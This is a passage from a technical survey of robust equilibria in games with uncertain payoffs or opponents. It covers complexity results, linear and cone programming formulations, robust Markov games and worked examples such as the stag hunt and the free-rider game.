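Player 2 observes everything. Player 1 sees only a number, which is 0 after Left, 1 after Centre and 1/2 after Right, and knows its average $h$, so an even mix of Left and Centre looks the same to player 1 as Right. When $h$ is at most 1/2, player 1 knows only that the probability of Left lies between $1-2h$ and $1-h$.

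Top's expected payoff is the probability of Left, Bottom's is one minus that, and an even mix of the two earns 1/2 for certain. Top is therefore the robust best response when $h$ is below 1/4, Bottom when $h$ is above 1/2, and the even mix in between. Only these three strategies are needed, so the algorithm gives a label to each of them and to each of player 2's three actions. As before, a label is present when its strategy is unused or a best response.

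If the algorithm drops Top's label, player 1 starts with Top, player 2 replies with Left, and Top is the best response to Left. That is already an equilibrium. Dropping Centre's label from there leads to another one:

1. Player 2 moves weight from Left to Centre until $h$ reaches 1/4, where the even mix becomes as good as Top.
2. Player 1 moves weight from Top to the even mix. When the overall probability of Top has fallen to 2/3, Centre is as good as Left for player 2.

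The second step restores Centre's label. In the new equilibrium, player 1 plays Top with probability 2/3, and player 2 plays Left with probability 3/4 and Centre with probability 1/4. Dropping the even mix's label first instead leads to (Bottom, Centre), the third and last equilibrium.

An ordinary table of guarantees would have put the mixed equilibrium in the wrong place. Top guarantees 1 against Left and 0 against Centre, so averaging the table's entries would give 1/2 against an even mix of the two. Top actually guarantees 0 against that mix, because the message would be the same if player 2 always played Right.

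In an ordinary game, the region where an action is a best response is a polytope. When payoffs are known only within a set, the region can be a union of several polytopes. Perchet gives an example in which player 1 receives two signals and Top is a best response if either signal is at most 1/4, which makes the region L-shaped. To handle this, we can cut the region into polytopes and give each piece its own labelled copy of Top. The copies are the same strategy, so their probabilities can be added at the end.

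The path argument also needs a non-degeneracy condition. In an ordinary game, the condition is that a strategy using $k$ actions has at most $k$ best responses. Perchet imposes the same rule with the labelled mixed strategies in place of the actions. Under this condition, every path ends at an equilibrium, and an odd number of labelled points represent equilibria. The condition is much harder to check here than in ordinary games, where it holds whenever the payoffs are in general position. The labelled strategies depend on both the payoffs and the messages, and Perchet leaves open which games satisfy the condition.

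Perchet's 2020 paper adapts Lemke-Howson to robust games that fail the linear condition, again assuming non-degeneracy. The algorithm needs a finite list of labelled strategies, which some of these games don't have. In the vendors' game with a single season, the best response $(1+q)/(4-q)$ takes every value from 1/4 to 2/3 as $q$ changes, so no finite list contains them all. Perchet's 2018 paper points out that linked payoffs can cause this, but the vendors' game is a counterexample to the paper's remark that it can't happen if both players have only two actions.

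### Round uncertainty sets

Statistical estimates of payoffs usually have round error regions, because large errors in several payoffs at once are less likely than a large error in one. In 2005 Shunsuke Hayashi, Nobuo Yamashita and Masao Fukushima formulated robust equilibria for payoffs known only to lie in such regions as a *second-order cone complementarity problem*. The second-order cone, which is shaped like an ice-cream cone in three dimensions, is the set of pairs $(t, z)$ in which the number $t$ is at least the Euclidean length $\lVert z \rVert$ of the vector $z$.

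In a simple case, player 1 knows each column of $A$ up to an error vector of length at most $r$, and the errors in different columns are independent. The worst error in every column points directly against $x$, so player 1 maximises

$$x^\top A y - r \lVert x \rVert .$$

The penalty is smallest when $x$ spreads its probability evenly, so doubt about payoffs pushes the player towards mixing. One can write the optimality conditions with a vector $d$, the worst shift of the row payoffs, and a number $t$:

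$$x_i \ge 0,\quad v - (Ay)_i - d_i \ge 0,\quad \text{at least one of them zero for each } i,$$

$$\lVert x \rVert \le t,\quad \lVert d \rVert \le r,\quad t\,r + x^\top d = 0 .$$

The first line is the familiar LCP with shifted payoffs. The second line, its counterpart for cones, requires $(t, x)$ and $(r, d)$ to lie in the cone and be perpendicular. For $r > 0$, this is possible only if $t = \lVert x \rVert$ and $d = -r\,x/\lVert x \rVert$. Hayashi and colleagues also cover uncertainty about the opponent's strategy, which leads to a problem of the same type.

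These games satisfy the linear condition on columns, but their equilibria can still be irrational. Suppose player 2 has a single column, and player 1's two rows have nominal payoffs 1 and 0, with an error vector of length at most 2. Player 1 maximises the worst-case payoff $p - 2\sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$ over the probability $p$ of the first row. Setting the derivative to zero gives $p = \tfrac12(1 + 1/\sqrt7) \approx 0.69$, which is irrational even though player 2 has no choice to make. The irrationality comes from the curved boundary of the set, whereas in the vendors' game it came from the link between columns.

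A round set also has no corners, so Lemke-Howson has no edges to follow. Solvers for cone problems instead approach a solution through a sequence of smoothed problems. They are usually guaranteed to converge only if the problem is monotone, and the complementarity problem for an ordinary two-player game is monotone only if $A + B = 0$. For general games these solvers are heuristics, much like the descent methods for the multilinear system.

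### Partly known probabilities

Loizou's model is for players who know something about the likely payoffs but not their exact distribution. It falls between Harsanyi's model and that of Aghassi and Bertsimas. Each player considers a set of probability distributions over payoff tables and prepares for the worst one. Players may also be averse to risk, so each evaluates a strategy by its *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average payoff over the worst share of cases, say the worst 5%. When the share is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average.

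Loizou shows that this model contains the earlier ones as special cases. If the set holds a single distribution and players care about the plain average, the game is a Bayesian game without private information. If the set holds every distribution over an uncertainty set, the worst distribution puts all its weight on the worst payoff table, which gives the robust game. Risk aversion can also lead to the robust game. If the vendors know that the season is equally likely to be entirely wet or entirely dry, but each cares only about the worse half of cases, each maximises the smaller of $p(3-2q)$ and $(1-p)(1+q)$, as they would if the weather were completely unknown.

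If players care only about their average payoff, knowing the mean payoffs is enough, and the game is again an ordinary one with those means as entries. For sets of distributions described by linear constraints, Loizou proves that the equilibria can again be found by solving a multilinear system and dropping the auxiliary unknowns from its solutions. The method for polyhedral sets therefore also works here, with the same drawbacks.

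### Distance from the Nash equilibria

Crespi and colleagues compare a robust game with its *nominal* version, in which every player is certain of one particular payoff table. They prove that each robust-optimization equilibrium is an approximate Nash equilibrium of the nominal game. Radi (2017) had already shown this with the same co-authors in *Robust games*, and the newer paper interprets the size of the error as the *opportunity cost of uncertainty*, the extra payoff a player could get by reducing their own uncertainty while the opponents' strategies stay the same.

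The proof is short for finite games. Let $A$ be the nominal matrix, let $(x, y)$ be a robust equilibrium, and suppose that no payoff can differ from its nominal value by more than $r$. Let $x^\circ$ be player 1's ordinary best response to $y$. Then

$$x^\top A y \;\ge\; \min_{A'} x^\top A' y \;\ge\; \min_{A'} x^{\circ\top} A' y \;\ge\; x^{\circ\top} A y - r .$$

The middle step holds because $x$ is a robust best response. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the pair is an $r$-approximate equilibrium of the nominal game.

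If the vendors know only that the share of rainy days is between 0.45 and 0.55, they have a robust equilibrium in which each stocks umbrellas with probability 16/29, or about 0.55. When the true share is exactly 0.5, a vendor could gain about 0.08 by always stocking umbrellas, in a game whose highest payoff is 1.5. As the interval shrinks, the robust equilibrium approaches the Nash equilibrium, where that probability is 2/3. Crespi and colleagues prove that robust equilibria converge smoothly in this way when the payoffs meet regularity conditions.

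The inequality also shows that a little uncertainty about payoffs can't make games easy to solve. Any algorithm that finds robust equilibria when payoffs can be off by up to $r$ also finds $r$-approximate Nash equilibria. If $r$ is below the constant in Rubinstein's theorem, finding either kind of equilibrium requires at least quasi-polynomial time under the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, whatever the shape of the uncertainty sets.

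Crespi and colleagues also prove a converse, that any approximate Nash equilibrium is a robust equilibrium for some choice of uncertainty sets. So the assumption that players guard against uncertainty in their payoffs can, by itself, explain almost any nearly optimal behaviour. It yields predictions only when the shape and size of the sets are fixed.

Some robust equilibria also have no Nash equilibrium as their counterpart. Crespi and colleagues give an example with two identical firms that choose how much to produce. When payoffs are known, the firms produce the same amount in the only equilibrium. Enough uncertainty creates several equilibria, including some in which the firms produce different amounts. This can happen because a firm that prepares for the worst case doesn't always cut its output when its rival produces more, so the two firms' best-response curves can cross more than once.

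## Zero-sum games with uncertain payoffs

*Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) proves that finding a robust equilibrium of a zero-sum game is PPAD-hard when each payoff has its own uncertainty interval. The problem is hard even though it combines two easy ones. When the payoffs are known, an equilibrium can be found by linear programming, and when they lie in separate intervals, a player can find a robust best response by replacing each payoff with the lower end of its interval.

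### Hiding a general game inside a zero-sum one

The proof takes an arbitrary two-player game $(A, B)$ and builds a zero-sum game with uncertain payoffs that has the same equilibria. Subtracting a large constant from every payoff doesn't change any best response, so one may assume that no entry of $A$ or $B$ is positive. In the zero-sum game, player 2 pays player 1 an amount that both know only to within an error:

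$$\frac{a_{ij} - b_{ij}}{2} \;\pm\; \frac{|a_{ij} + b_{ij}|}{2}.$$

Since $a_{ij} + b_{ij}$ is not positive, its absolute value is $-(a_{ij}+b_{ij})$. Player 1 fears the lowest payment, which is

$$\frac{a_{ij} - b_{ij}}{2} + \frac{a_{ij} + b_{ij}}{2} = a_{ij}.$$

Player 2's worst case is the highest payoff to player 1, $-b_{ij}$, which gives player 2 a payoff of $b_{ij}$. So player 1 acts as if the payoff table were $A$, and player 2 as if it were $B$.

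For example, if $a = -1$ and $b = -3$, the nominal payment is 1 and the error is ±2. The payment lies between −1 and 3, so player 1 plans for a worst-case payoff of −1 and player 2 plans for −3.

The stag hunt shows the reduction on a whole game. Subtracting 8 from every payoff leaves 0 for both hunters if both hunt stag, and −7 for both if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets −8 and the other gets −7. The zero-sum version has these payments to player 1:

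| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 0 | −0.5 ± 7.5 |
| **Hare** | 0.5 ± 7.5 | 0 ± 7 |

The lowest payments are 0 and −8 in the first row and −7 and −7 in the second, which are player 1's payoffs in the shifted stag hunt. The highest payments are 0 and 7 in the first row and 8 and 7 in the second, and their negatives are player 2's payoffs in the same game.

Without the errors, hare is better for each player whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to hunt hare. Adding the errors gives the game all three equilibria of the stag hunt. Each player's guaranteed payoff is 0 in the stag equilibrium but only −7 in the hare equilibrium, whereas all equilibria of an ordinary zero-sum game give the same payoffs.

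One player's gain is still the other's loss, and both players consider the same set of payoffs possible. But each guards against a different worst case, so their guaranteed payoffs need not sum to zero.

Replacing each payoff interval with its worst endpoint turns the robust game into an ordinary two-player game, so the problem is also in PPAD and hence PPAD-complete. The reduction preserves regrets exactly, so the lower bounds for approximate equilibria also apply. For a small enough constant ε, finding an ε-approximate robust equilibrium of a zero-sum game requires quasi-polynomial time, assuming the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD.

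### Which errors do the damage

Let $R$ be the matrix of nominal payments to player 1, and let $E$ be the matrix whose entry $e_{ij}$ is the size of the error in cell $(i,j)$. Player 1's payoff matrix is $R - E$ and player 2's is $-R - E$, which sum to $-2E$. The pattern of errors therefore determines how far the game is from zero-sum.

If every cell has the same error, each player loses a fixed amount in every outcome, so the equilibria are those of the nominal game. More generally, suppose $e_{ij} = f_i + g_j$, where $f_i$ depends only on the row and $g_j$ only on the column. Player 1 can't influence $g_j$, and player 2 can't influence $f_i$. The equilibria are therefore those of the ordinary zero-sum game with payments $r_{ij} - f_i + g_j$, which an LP solves.

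If the error is instead a product of a row factor and a column factor, the two payoff tables sum to a rank-one matrix, and the polynomial-time algorithm for such games applies. In hard instances, the error must therefore have a more complicated pattern.

An approximate robust equilibrium is also easy to compute when the errors are nearly uniform. If all the errors lie between $e_{\min}$ and $e_{\max}$, a player's guarantee is below their nominal payoff by an amount in that range. Any equilibrium of the nominal game is therefore an approximate robust equilibrium with regret at most $e_{\max} - e_{\min}$, and an LP can find one.

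### Robustness as a penalty

Uncertainty sets don't have to consist of intervals. Let $\mathcal E$ be any set of error matrices that player 1 considers possible. The guaranteed payoff is

$$\min_{E \in \mathcal E} x^\top (R + E)\, y \;=\; x^\top R\, y - \Omega(x,y), \qquad \Omega(x,y) = \max_{E \in \mathcal E} \bigl(-x^\top E\, y\bigr).$$

The robust player behaves like an ordinary player who knows the payoffs but whose payoff is reduced by a penalty $\Omega$ that depends on the strategies. Machine-learning researchers call such a penalty a *regulariser* and often add one to make training more stable. McMahan and colleagues use this formula to show that the robust equilibria of a game are the Nash equilibria of a suitable regularised game. The result also holds in the other direction, so a strategy computed with a regulariser is guaranteed against a particular set of errors in the payoffs.

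Entropy is a common regulariser. It rewards a player for mixing by adding $-\alpha \sum_i x_i \ln x_i$ to the payoff, for some $\alpha > 0$. Up to a constant, this is how a robust player behaves who fears errors $e_1, \dots, e_n$ in the payoffs of the $n$ actions that satisfy

$$\frac1n \sum_i \exp(-e_i/\alpha) \le 1 .$$

The worst error for action $i$ is $-\alpha \ln(n x_i)$, which lowers the action's payoff if the player uses it with probability above $1/n$ and raises it if the probability is below $1/n$. The player never guards against errors that lower every payoff at once. With two actions and $\alpha = 1$, for example, if one payoff falls by 0.5, the other must rise by at least about 1.05.

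### Penalties that split between the players

The trick of separating row and column parts works for penalties as well. McMahan and colleagues call an uncertainty set *player-decomposable* if its penalty is the sum of a function of $x$ and a function of $y$. Suppose player 1's penalty is $f_1(x) + g_1(y)$ and player 2's is $f_2(x) + g_2(y)$. Player 1 can ignore $g_1(y)$ and player 2 can ignore $f_2(x)$, so the equilibria are those of a zero-sum game in which player 1 receives

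$$x^\top R\, y - f_1(x) + g_2(y).$$

Because $f_1$ and $g_2$ are convex, this payoff is concave in $x$ and convex in $y$, so von Neumann's minimax theorem still applies. The set is *efficiently* player-decomposable if the functions are also simple enough that the resulting optimisation problem can be solved in polynomial time.

The penalty doesn't depend on $y$ for two common kinds of uncertainty set. An $L_\infty$ ball limits the largest single error to $\alpha$, so the penalty is the constant $\alpha$. An $L_1$ ball for each column limits the sum of the absolute errors in that column to $\alpha$. In every column, the adversary puts the whole error on the row that player 1 uses most, so the penalty is $\alpha \max_i x_i$.

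If instead a single budget $\alpha$ covers the whole table, the adversary puts all of it on the most likely cell. The penalty is then $\alpha \max_i x_i \cdot \max_j y_j$, which can't be written as a term in $x$ plus a term in $y$.

Suppose now that player 1 fears errors of up to $\alpha$ in total in each column, and player 2 fears errors of up to $\beta$ in total in each row. The maximum of the $x_i$ becomes a variable $t$ with one constraint per row, and LP duality handles player 2's penalty. The whole game is then one LP:

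$$\max_{x,w,t,v}\; v - \alpha t \quad\text{subject to}\quad v \le \sum_i r_{ij} x_i + w_j \;\text{ for every } j,\quad x_i \le t \;\text{ for every } i,$$

$$\textstyle\sum_j w_j \le \beta,\quad \sum_i x_i = 1,\quad x, w \ge 0 .$$

When $\alpha = \beta = 0$, the problem is the classical LP for a security strategy. The optimal $x$ is player 1's equilibrium strategy, and the dual LP gives player 2's.

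In the earlier zero-sum example with rows (3, 0) and (1, 2), when $\alpha = \beta = 0.4$, player 1 raises the first row's probability from 0.25 to 0.35 and player 2 lowers the first column's from 0.5 to 0.4. The nominal expected payment falls from 1.5 to 1.46. Player 1 can count on only 1.20, and player 2 must be prepared to pay 1.70.

When each column has its own round uncertainty set, the penalty $\alpha \lVert x \rVert$ is also separable. The LP then becomes a second-order cone program, so these sets, which Lemke-Howson cannot handle, cause no serious difficulty in a zero-sum game.

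### Games that move between states

In a *Markov game*, the players play a matrix game at each of a sequence of stages, and the current state determines which game it is. Their actions determine the payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. If the game is zero-sum and its payoffs and transition probabilities are known, one can solve it backwards from the last stage. An LP solves the matrix game at each state of that stage. The values of these games then become part of the payoffs at the stage before, and so on.

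Worst-case backward induction requires the uncertainty to be *rectangular*, meaning that errors in one state give no information about errors in other states. McMahan and colleagues show that, under this condition, robust and regularised Markov games are also equivalent, with one penalty for each state the players visit.

They also state that robust equilibria of zero-sum Markov games take polynomial time to compute when the payoff uncertainty in every state is efficiently player-decomposable. This claim needs a further condition. In a single matrix game, player 1 can ignore the penalty that depends only on $y$, but in a Markov game player 1's earlier actions affect the next state and therefore which penalty applies. For example, each cell of the first-stage table can lead to its own state, where neither player has a choice and the payoff is uncertain by ±$e_{ij}$. Every uncertainty set is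 then a trivial $L_\infty$ ball, yet the first stage is the hard game from the reduction.

The method works if the two players' penalties have the same sum in every state of a stage, for instance when all the $L_\infty$ balls in a stage have the same radius. The players' continuation values then sum to a constant at each stage, so one LP per state and stage is enough. With $L_1$ balls, the penalty depends on how evenly the players mix, so the sum can differ between states even when the radius is the same.

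Uncertainty about where play moves next makes the problem hard even if the payoffs are known. McMahan and colleagues prove PPAD-hardness for games with two states and two stages. The following construction shows that the problem is still hard when every cell has the same radius. Take a game $(A, B)$ whose payoffs lie between −1 and 0, and fix a radius $\rho \le 1/2$, so that each player thinks any transition probability could be off by up to $\rho$.

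- In the second stage, one state pays player 1 the amount $1/\rho$ and the other pays $-1/\rho$.
- In the first stage, cell $(i,j)$ pays player 1 the amount $a_{ij} - 1 + 1/\rho$ and leads to the good state with nominal probability $\rho\,|a_{ij}+b_{ij}|/2$.

The nominal probability of the good state is at most $\rho$, so in player 1's worst case play never reaches that state, and player 1 gets a payoff of $a_{ij} - 1$. In player 2's worst case the probability is higher than nominal by $\rho$, and player 2 gets a payoff of $b_{ij} - 1$. The players therefore face the game $(A, B)$ with every payoff lowered by 1. For example, if $\rho = 0.1$, $a = -0.2$ and $b = -0.6$, the first payment is 8.8 and the nominal probability is 0.04. Player 1's worst-case payoff is $8.8 - 10 = -1.2$. Player 2's is $-1.6$, which occurs when the probability is 0.14.

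### One worst case for both players

A game with uncertain payoffs can stay zero-sum if nature, which resolves the uncertainty, acts against one player and for the other, because a single worst case then determines both payoffs. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) uses this model for zero-sum games that move between states. In a matrix game where the payoffs to the player nature opposes lie in independent intervals, we can set each payoff to the lower end of its interval and solve the resulting ordinary zero-sum game with one LP.

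A zero-sum game with uncertain payoffs may have no equilibrium when those payoffs are linked. One example is matching pennies with a stake of 1 and an added side payment of 1/2 that depends on player 2's coin. Player 2 either pays it after showing heads and receives it after showing tails, or the reverse, and neither player knows which. Suppose nature, knowing both mixed strategies, picks the rule that favors player 2. Player 2 then earns 1/2 in side payments by always showing the same side, but nothing on average by mixing evenly. Player 2 therefore does best by always showing the side that player 1 shows less often. But player 1 then does best by matching it, and player 2 wants to switch.

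If player 2 instead fears the less favourable rule, as in the model of Aghassi and Bertsimas, the game has equilibria, including the one where both players mix evenly. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025) gives an example of a zero-sum Markov game that has no stationary equilibrium when the players share a worst case. When each player has their own worst case and cares about the long-run average payoff, stationary equilibria exist under suitable conditions. The algorithm for finding them still has to solve ordinary matrix games for Nash equilibria, which is the hard part.

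### Settling for correlated equilibria

In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and tells each player their part. No player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator. The conditions are linear, and simple learning procedures lead to these equilibria.

In an ordinary two-player zero-sum game, finding a correlated equilibrium also gives a Nash equilibrium, because each player's marginal distribution is an equilibrium strategy. This can fail when payoffs are uncertain. In the zero-sum version of the stag hunt, a mediator may tell both players to hunt stag or both to hunt hare, each with probability 1/2, and neither gains by ignoring the instructions. But if both choose independently with those probabilities, each would do better by always hunting stag.

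Researchers studying robust Markov games with many players have therefore turned to correlated equilibria, and much of the recent work studies how much data it takes to learn one. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) considers a learner who knows the payoffs and can sample next states from the nominal game. Each player guards against errors of up to $\rho$, in total variation distance, in the distribution of the next state, separately for every state and combination of actions.

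Earlier algorithms for this model sampled every combination of actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of players. In an ordinary game, the players can avoid this by each learning from the outcomes of random joint play. That fails here because the average of the worst-case values can differ from the worst-case value of the averaged distribution. Suppose two equally likely combinations lead to two different states, worth 0 and 1, and $\rho = 1/2$. The worst-case values are 0 and 1/2, which average to 1/4. A player who saw only the averaged distribution, an even chance of each state, would compute a worst-case value of 0.

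Wang's algorithm works backwards through the stages. In each round the players draw a combination of actions, and the learner samples a whole batch of next states for that combination. Each player estimates their own worst case from the batch and then shifts probability towards actions that have done well. Wang proves that about

$$\frac{S A_* H^5 D^4}{\eta^4}$$

samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Here $S$ is the number of states, $H$ the number of stages, $A_*$ the largest number of actions any player has and $\eta$ the allowed regret in total payoff. $D$ is the smaller of $H$ and $1/\rho$ when all players have the same radius. The fourth power of $1/\eta$ appears because the number of rounds and the size of each batch both grow as $1/\eta^2$.

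With ten actions each, ten stages, $\rho = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, this bound is smaller than the best earlier one for ten players but larger for five, ignoring logarithmic factors. For two players, the number of action combinations is only the size of the payoff table, and the earlier bound also covers robust Nash equilibria. A robust Nash equilibrium then needs a manageable number of samples, but computing the equilibrium from them is still hard.

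Shi, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the exponential growth by having each player first average the nominal transitions over the other players' actions and then guard against errors in that average. Because the worst case is taken after the averaging, random joint play provides the right data again. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) uses the same kind of uncertainty set in games with very many states and assumes that the nominal transitions and payoffs have a linear structure.

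Constraints on behaviour, such as a limit on accidents, also make equilibria harder to compute. In *Robust Constrained Markov Games*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call computing an exact equilibrium intractable when every player must also meet the constraints under model uncertainty. They instead solve a relaxed problem, whose solution is an exact equilibrium whenever the relaxation is tight.

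## Players who guard against changes in their opponents' strategies

A player can know every payoff and still be unsure what the opponent will do. The set of strategies that player 1 guards against then depends on the opponent's strategy $y$.

### Opponents who are sometimes adversarial

Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, studies a simple version of this idea. With probability $\rho$ the opponent ignores their own payoff and does whatever hurts player 1 most. Otherwise the opponent plays a best response, as in a Nash equilibrium. Suppose only player 2 may turn adversarial, and let $y$ be the strategy of a rational player 2. Player 1's worst-case payoff is then

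$$(1-\rho)\, x^\top A y \;+\; \rho \min_j \sum_i a_{ij} x_i .$$

The minimum becomes one new variable $v$, as in the LP for a security strategy:

$$\max_{x,\,v}\; (1-\rho)\, x^\top (A y) + \rho\, v \quad\text{subject to}\quad v \le \sum_i a_{ij} x_i \;\text{ for every } j,\quad x \ge 0,\;\; \textstyle\sum_i x_i = 1 .$$

At $\rho = 0$ this is the Nash player's LP, and at $\rho = 1$ it is the LP for a security strategy. If both players may be adversarial, a rational player no longer solves exactly this LP, because the adversarial part of each player reacts to the other's overall strategy, including the other's adversarial part.

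Ganzfried's first example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers approach a one-lane bridge. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first earns 1 and the second loses 1. If both swerve they get 0, and if both go straight they lose 10 each. In the mixed Nash equilibrium each swerves with probability 0.9. When player 2 may be adversarial with probability $\rho \le 0.1$, player 1 still swerves with probability 0.9, because that keeps a rational player 2 indifferent between swerving and going straight. The adversary always goes straight, so a rational player 2 swerves more often, with probability $0.9/(1-\rho)$, which keeps the overall probability that player 2 swerves at 0.9. Above $\rho = 0.1$ that overall probability is below 0.9 even if a rational player 2 always swerves, so player 1 always swerves.

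In his second example, a defender protects one of three targets and an attacker picks one to attack. Only the attacker may be adversarial. The defender's equilibrium strategy changes in jumps.

| Probability $\rho$ of an adversarial attacker | Defender's probabilities | Defender's payoff against the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.314 | 0.31, 0.47, 0.22 | −3.06 |
| 0.314 to 0.569 | 0.44, 0.37, 0.19 | −1.77 |
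| 0.569 to 1 | 0.61, 0.01, 0.37 | −0.96 |

The first row is the Nash equilibrium strategy and the last is the security strategy. The middle one is neither.

Ganzfried proves that computing a safe equilibrium is PPAD-hard for any fixed probabilities of adversarial play below 1. The proof adds a sabotage action for each player to an arbitrary two-player game. If $k$ is the lowest payoff in the original game, both players get $k-1$ when one of them sabotages and $k-2$ when both do. A rational player never sabotages, because every other action gives a higher payoff, while an adversary always does, because sabotage lowers the opponent's payoff the most. A rational player therefore gets $k-1$ against an adversary whichever original action they choose, so the rational parts of the two strategies must form a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

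The problem is also in PPAD. To prove that a safe equilibrium exists, Ganzfried replaces each of the two players with a rational and an adversarial version. Each of the four resulting players receives a weighted sum of payoffs from two-player games against two of the others. This four-player game is a polymatrix game, and finding an exact equilibrium of such a game is in PPAD. So finding a safe equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, like finding a Nash equilibrium.

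For small games, Ganzfried solves a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each action that indicates whether the action is used. With random payoffs and $\rho = 0.05$, this took an average of 3.8 seconds for two players with 25 actions each, but 469 seconds for three players with five actions each. In a faster method, the rational and adversarial versions of each player repeatedly respond to the opponent's average strategy so far. With 25 actions per player, it took 0.03 seconds and left average errors of 0.04 to 0.05, on payoffs between 0 and 1. Taking the best of ten starting points cut the errors to about 0.005.

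### Moving probability at a cost

Lanzetti and colleagues let the opponent's strategy drift instead of occasionally replacing it. They use *optimal transport*, which measures how far apart two distributions are by the cost of turning one into the other. Let $d_{jk}$ be the distance between the opponent's actions $j$ and $k$, which is zero only if they are the same action. A transport plan $\gamma$ lists how much probability $\gamma_{jk}$ moves from $j$ to $k$. The ambiguity set $\mathcal B_\rho(y)$ contains every strategy $z$ that some plan can reach at a total cost of at most $\rho$:

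$$\sum_k \gamma_{jk} = y_j,\qquad \sum_j \gamma_{jk} = z_k,\qquad \sum_{j,k} d_{jk}\,\gamma_{jk} \le \rho,\qquad \gamma \ge 0 .$$

If every two different actions are at distance 1, the cost is the total variation distance from the matching pennies example. Other distances can encode which mistakes are likely. If an opponent chooses a low, medium or high price, neighbouring prices might be at distance 1 and the extremes at distance 2. With a budget of 0.1, up to 10% of the probability can then move from low to medium, but only 5% from low to high.

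To see what $\rho = 0.1$ means in each model, suppose the opponent's three actions have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and give player 1 payoffs of 10, 4 and 0, so that player 1's expected payoff is 6.2.

| What player 1 guards against | Worst expected payoff |
|---|---|
| An adversarial opponent with probability 0.1 | 5.58 |
| A shift of 0.1, with all actions at distance 1 | 5.2 |
| A shift of 0.1, with distances 1, 1 and 2 | 5.6 |

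Ganzfried's adversary replaces a tenth of the probability on each of the opponent's actions, whether the action is good or bad for player 1. Under total variation, the adversary takes the whole tenth from the column with the highest payoff for player 1, so player 1 loses more. When the distances between actions are unequal, the most damaging use of the budget is to move probability from the first action to the second, which lowers player 1's payoff by 6 per unit of budget.

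Lanzetti and colleagues also considered other kinds of ambiguity set, including balls defined by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between distributions. This divergence is infinite when the opponent uses an action to which $y$ gives no probability, so a ball around "always hunt stag" contains only that strategy and doesn't protect the player against any other. They similarly object that safe equilibria cannot protect against play outside the equilibrium. That seems wrong, because Ganzfried's adversary may use any action, and in the hardness proof it uses one that no rational player would choose.

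A *strategically robust equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are robust best responses to each other with respect to these sets. Lanzetti and colleagues prove that one always exists, for any $\rho$ and any number of players. They show that the ambiguity set changes continuously with $y$ and apply a fixed-point theorem to the players' best responses.

### The robust best response as a linear program

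The adversary could choose among infinitely many strategies $z$, and even measuring the distance from $y$ to one of them means solving an LP. Duality removes both difficulties. Write $c_k = \sum_i a_{ik}x_i$ for what player 1's strategy earns against column $k$, and charge the adversary a price $\lambda \ge 0$ per unit of transport. For every plan within the budget,

$$\sum_{j,k} \gamma_{jk}\, c_k \;\ge\; \sum_{j,k} \gamma_{jk}\,(c_k + \lambda d_{jk}) - \lambda\rho \;\ge\; \sum_j y_j \min_k\,(c_k + \lambda d_{jk}) - \lambda \rho .$$

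The last expression is a lower bound on player 1's payoff, and by strong duality it is exact at the best $\lambda$. In the three-action example with unequal distances, the best $\lambda$ is 6. At that value the adversary cannot gain by moving probability away from any column, so the bound is $6.2 - 0.6 = 5.6$.

Player 1 can choose $x$ and $\lambda$ together. With a variable $\xi_j$ for each minimum, the robust best response solves

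$$\max_{x,\,\lambda,\,\xi}\; \sum_j y_j\, \xi_j - \rho\lambda \quad\text{subject to}\quad \xi_j \le \sum_i a_{ik} x_i + \lambda d_{jk} \;\text{ for all } j, k,$$

where $\lambda \ge 0$ and $x$ is a probability distribution. The opponent's strategy appears only in the objective. Lanzetti and colleagues' computational results for two players all depend on this feature.

### When caution pays, and when it doesn't

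In the free-rider game, two players each decide whether to contribute to a public good, and one contribution is enough to provide it. The good is worth 1 to each player, and contributing costs 0.4.

| | Contribute | Don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 1 |
| **Don't** | 1, 0.6 | 0, 0 |

A player who contributes gets 0.6 whatever the other player does. A player who doesn't contribute gets 1 if the other contributes, which happens with probability $q$, and otherwise gets 0. In the mixed Nash equilibrium $q = 0.6$, and each player earns 0.6 on average.

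A player who guards against a total variation shift of $\rho$ plans for $q - \rho$ instead. The worst case is the same for every strategy, so the player can compare the two actions directly, and indifference requires $q = 0.6 + \rho$. Both players now contribute with probability $0.6 + \rho$, and each earns

$$0.6\,(0.6+\rho) + (0.4-\rho)(0.6+\rho) = (0.6+\rho)(1-\rho)$$

if the other follows the equilibrium. At $\rho = 0.2$ this is 0.64, the most that two players who contribute with the same probability can get. Beyond that they contribute too often, and from $\rho = 0.4$ both always contribute and are back at 0.6. A player who trusted the forecast at $\rho = 0.2$ could do better still, with 0.8 for never contributing, so the gain lasts only while both remain cautious.

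Lanzetti and colleagues call the effect "coordination via robustification" and find it in several other games. In one, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. A cautious firm behaves as if its production cost were higher, and when the firms are identical, each produces $\rho/3$ less than in the Nash equilibrium. The lower output raises the price, so both earn more as long as $\rho$ is not too large.

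The effect depends on what the players fear. In the stag hunt, a hunter fears that the partner will hunt hare. If the partner's strategy is "always stag", hunting stag guarantees $8(1-\rho)$, while hunting hare gives 1. The stag equilibrium therefore disappears when $\rho$ exceeds 7/8, and payoffs fall from 8 to 1. If a hare were worth 7, the stag equilibrium would disappear when $\rho$ exceeded 1/8.

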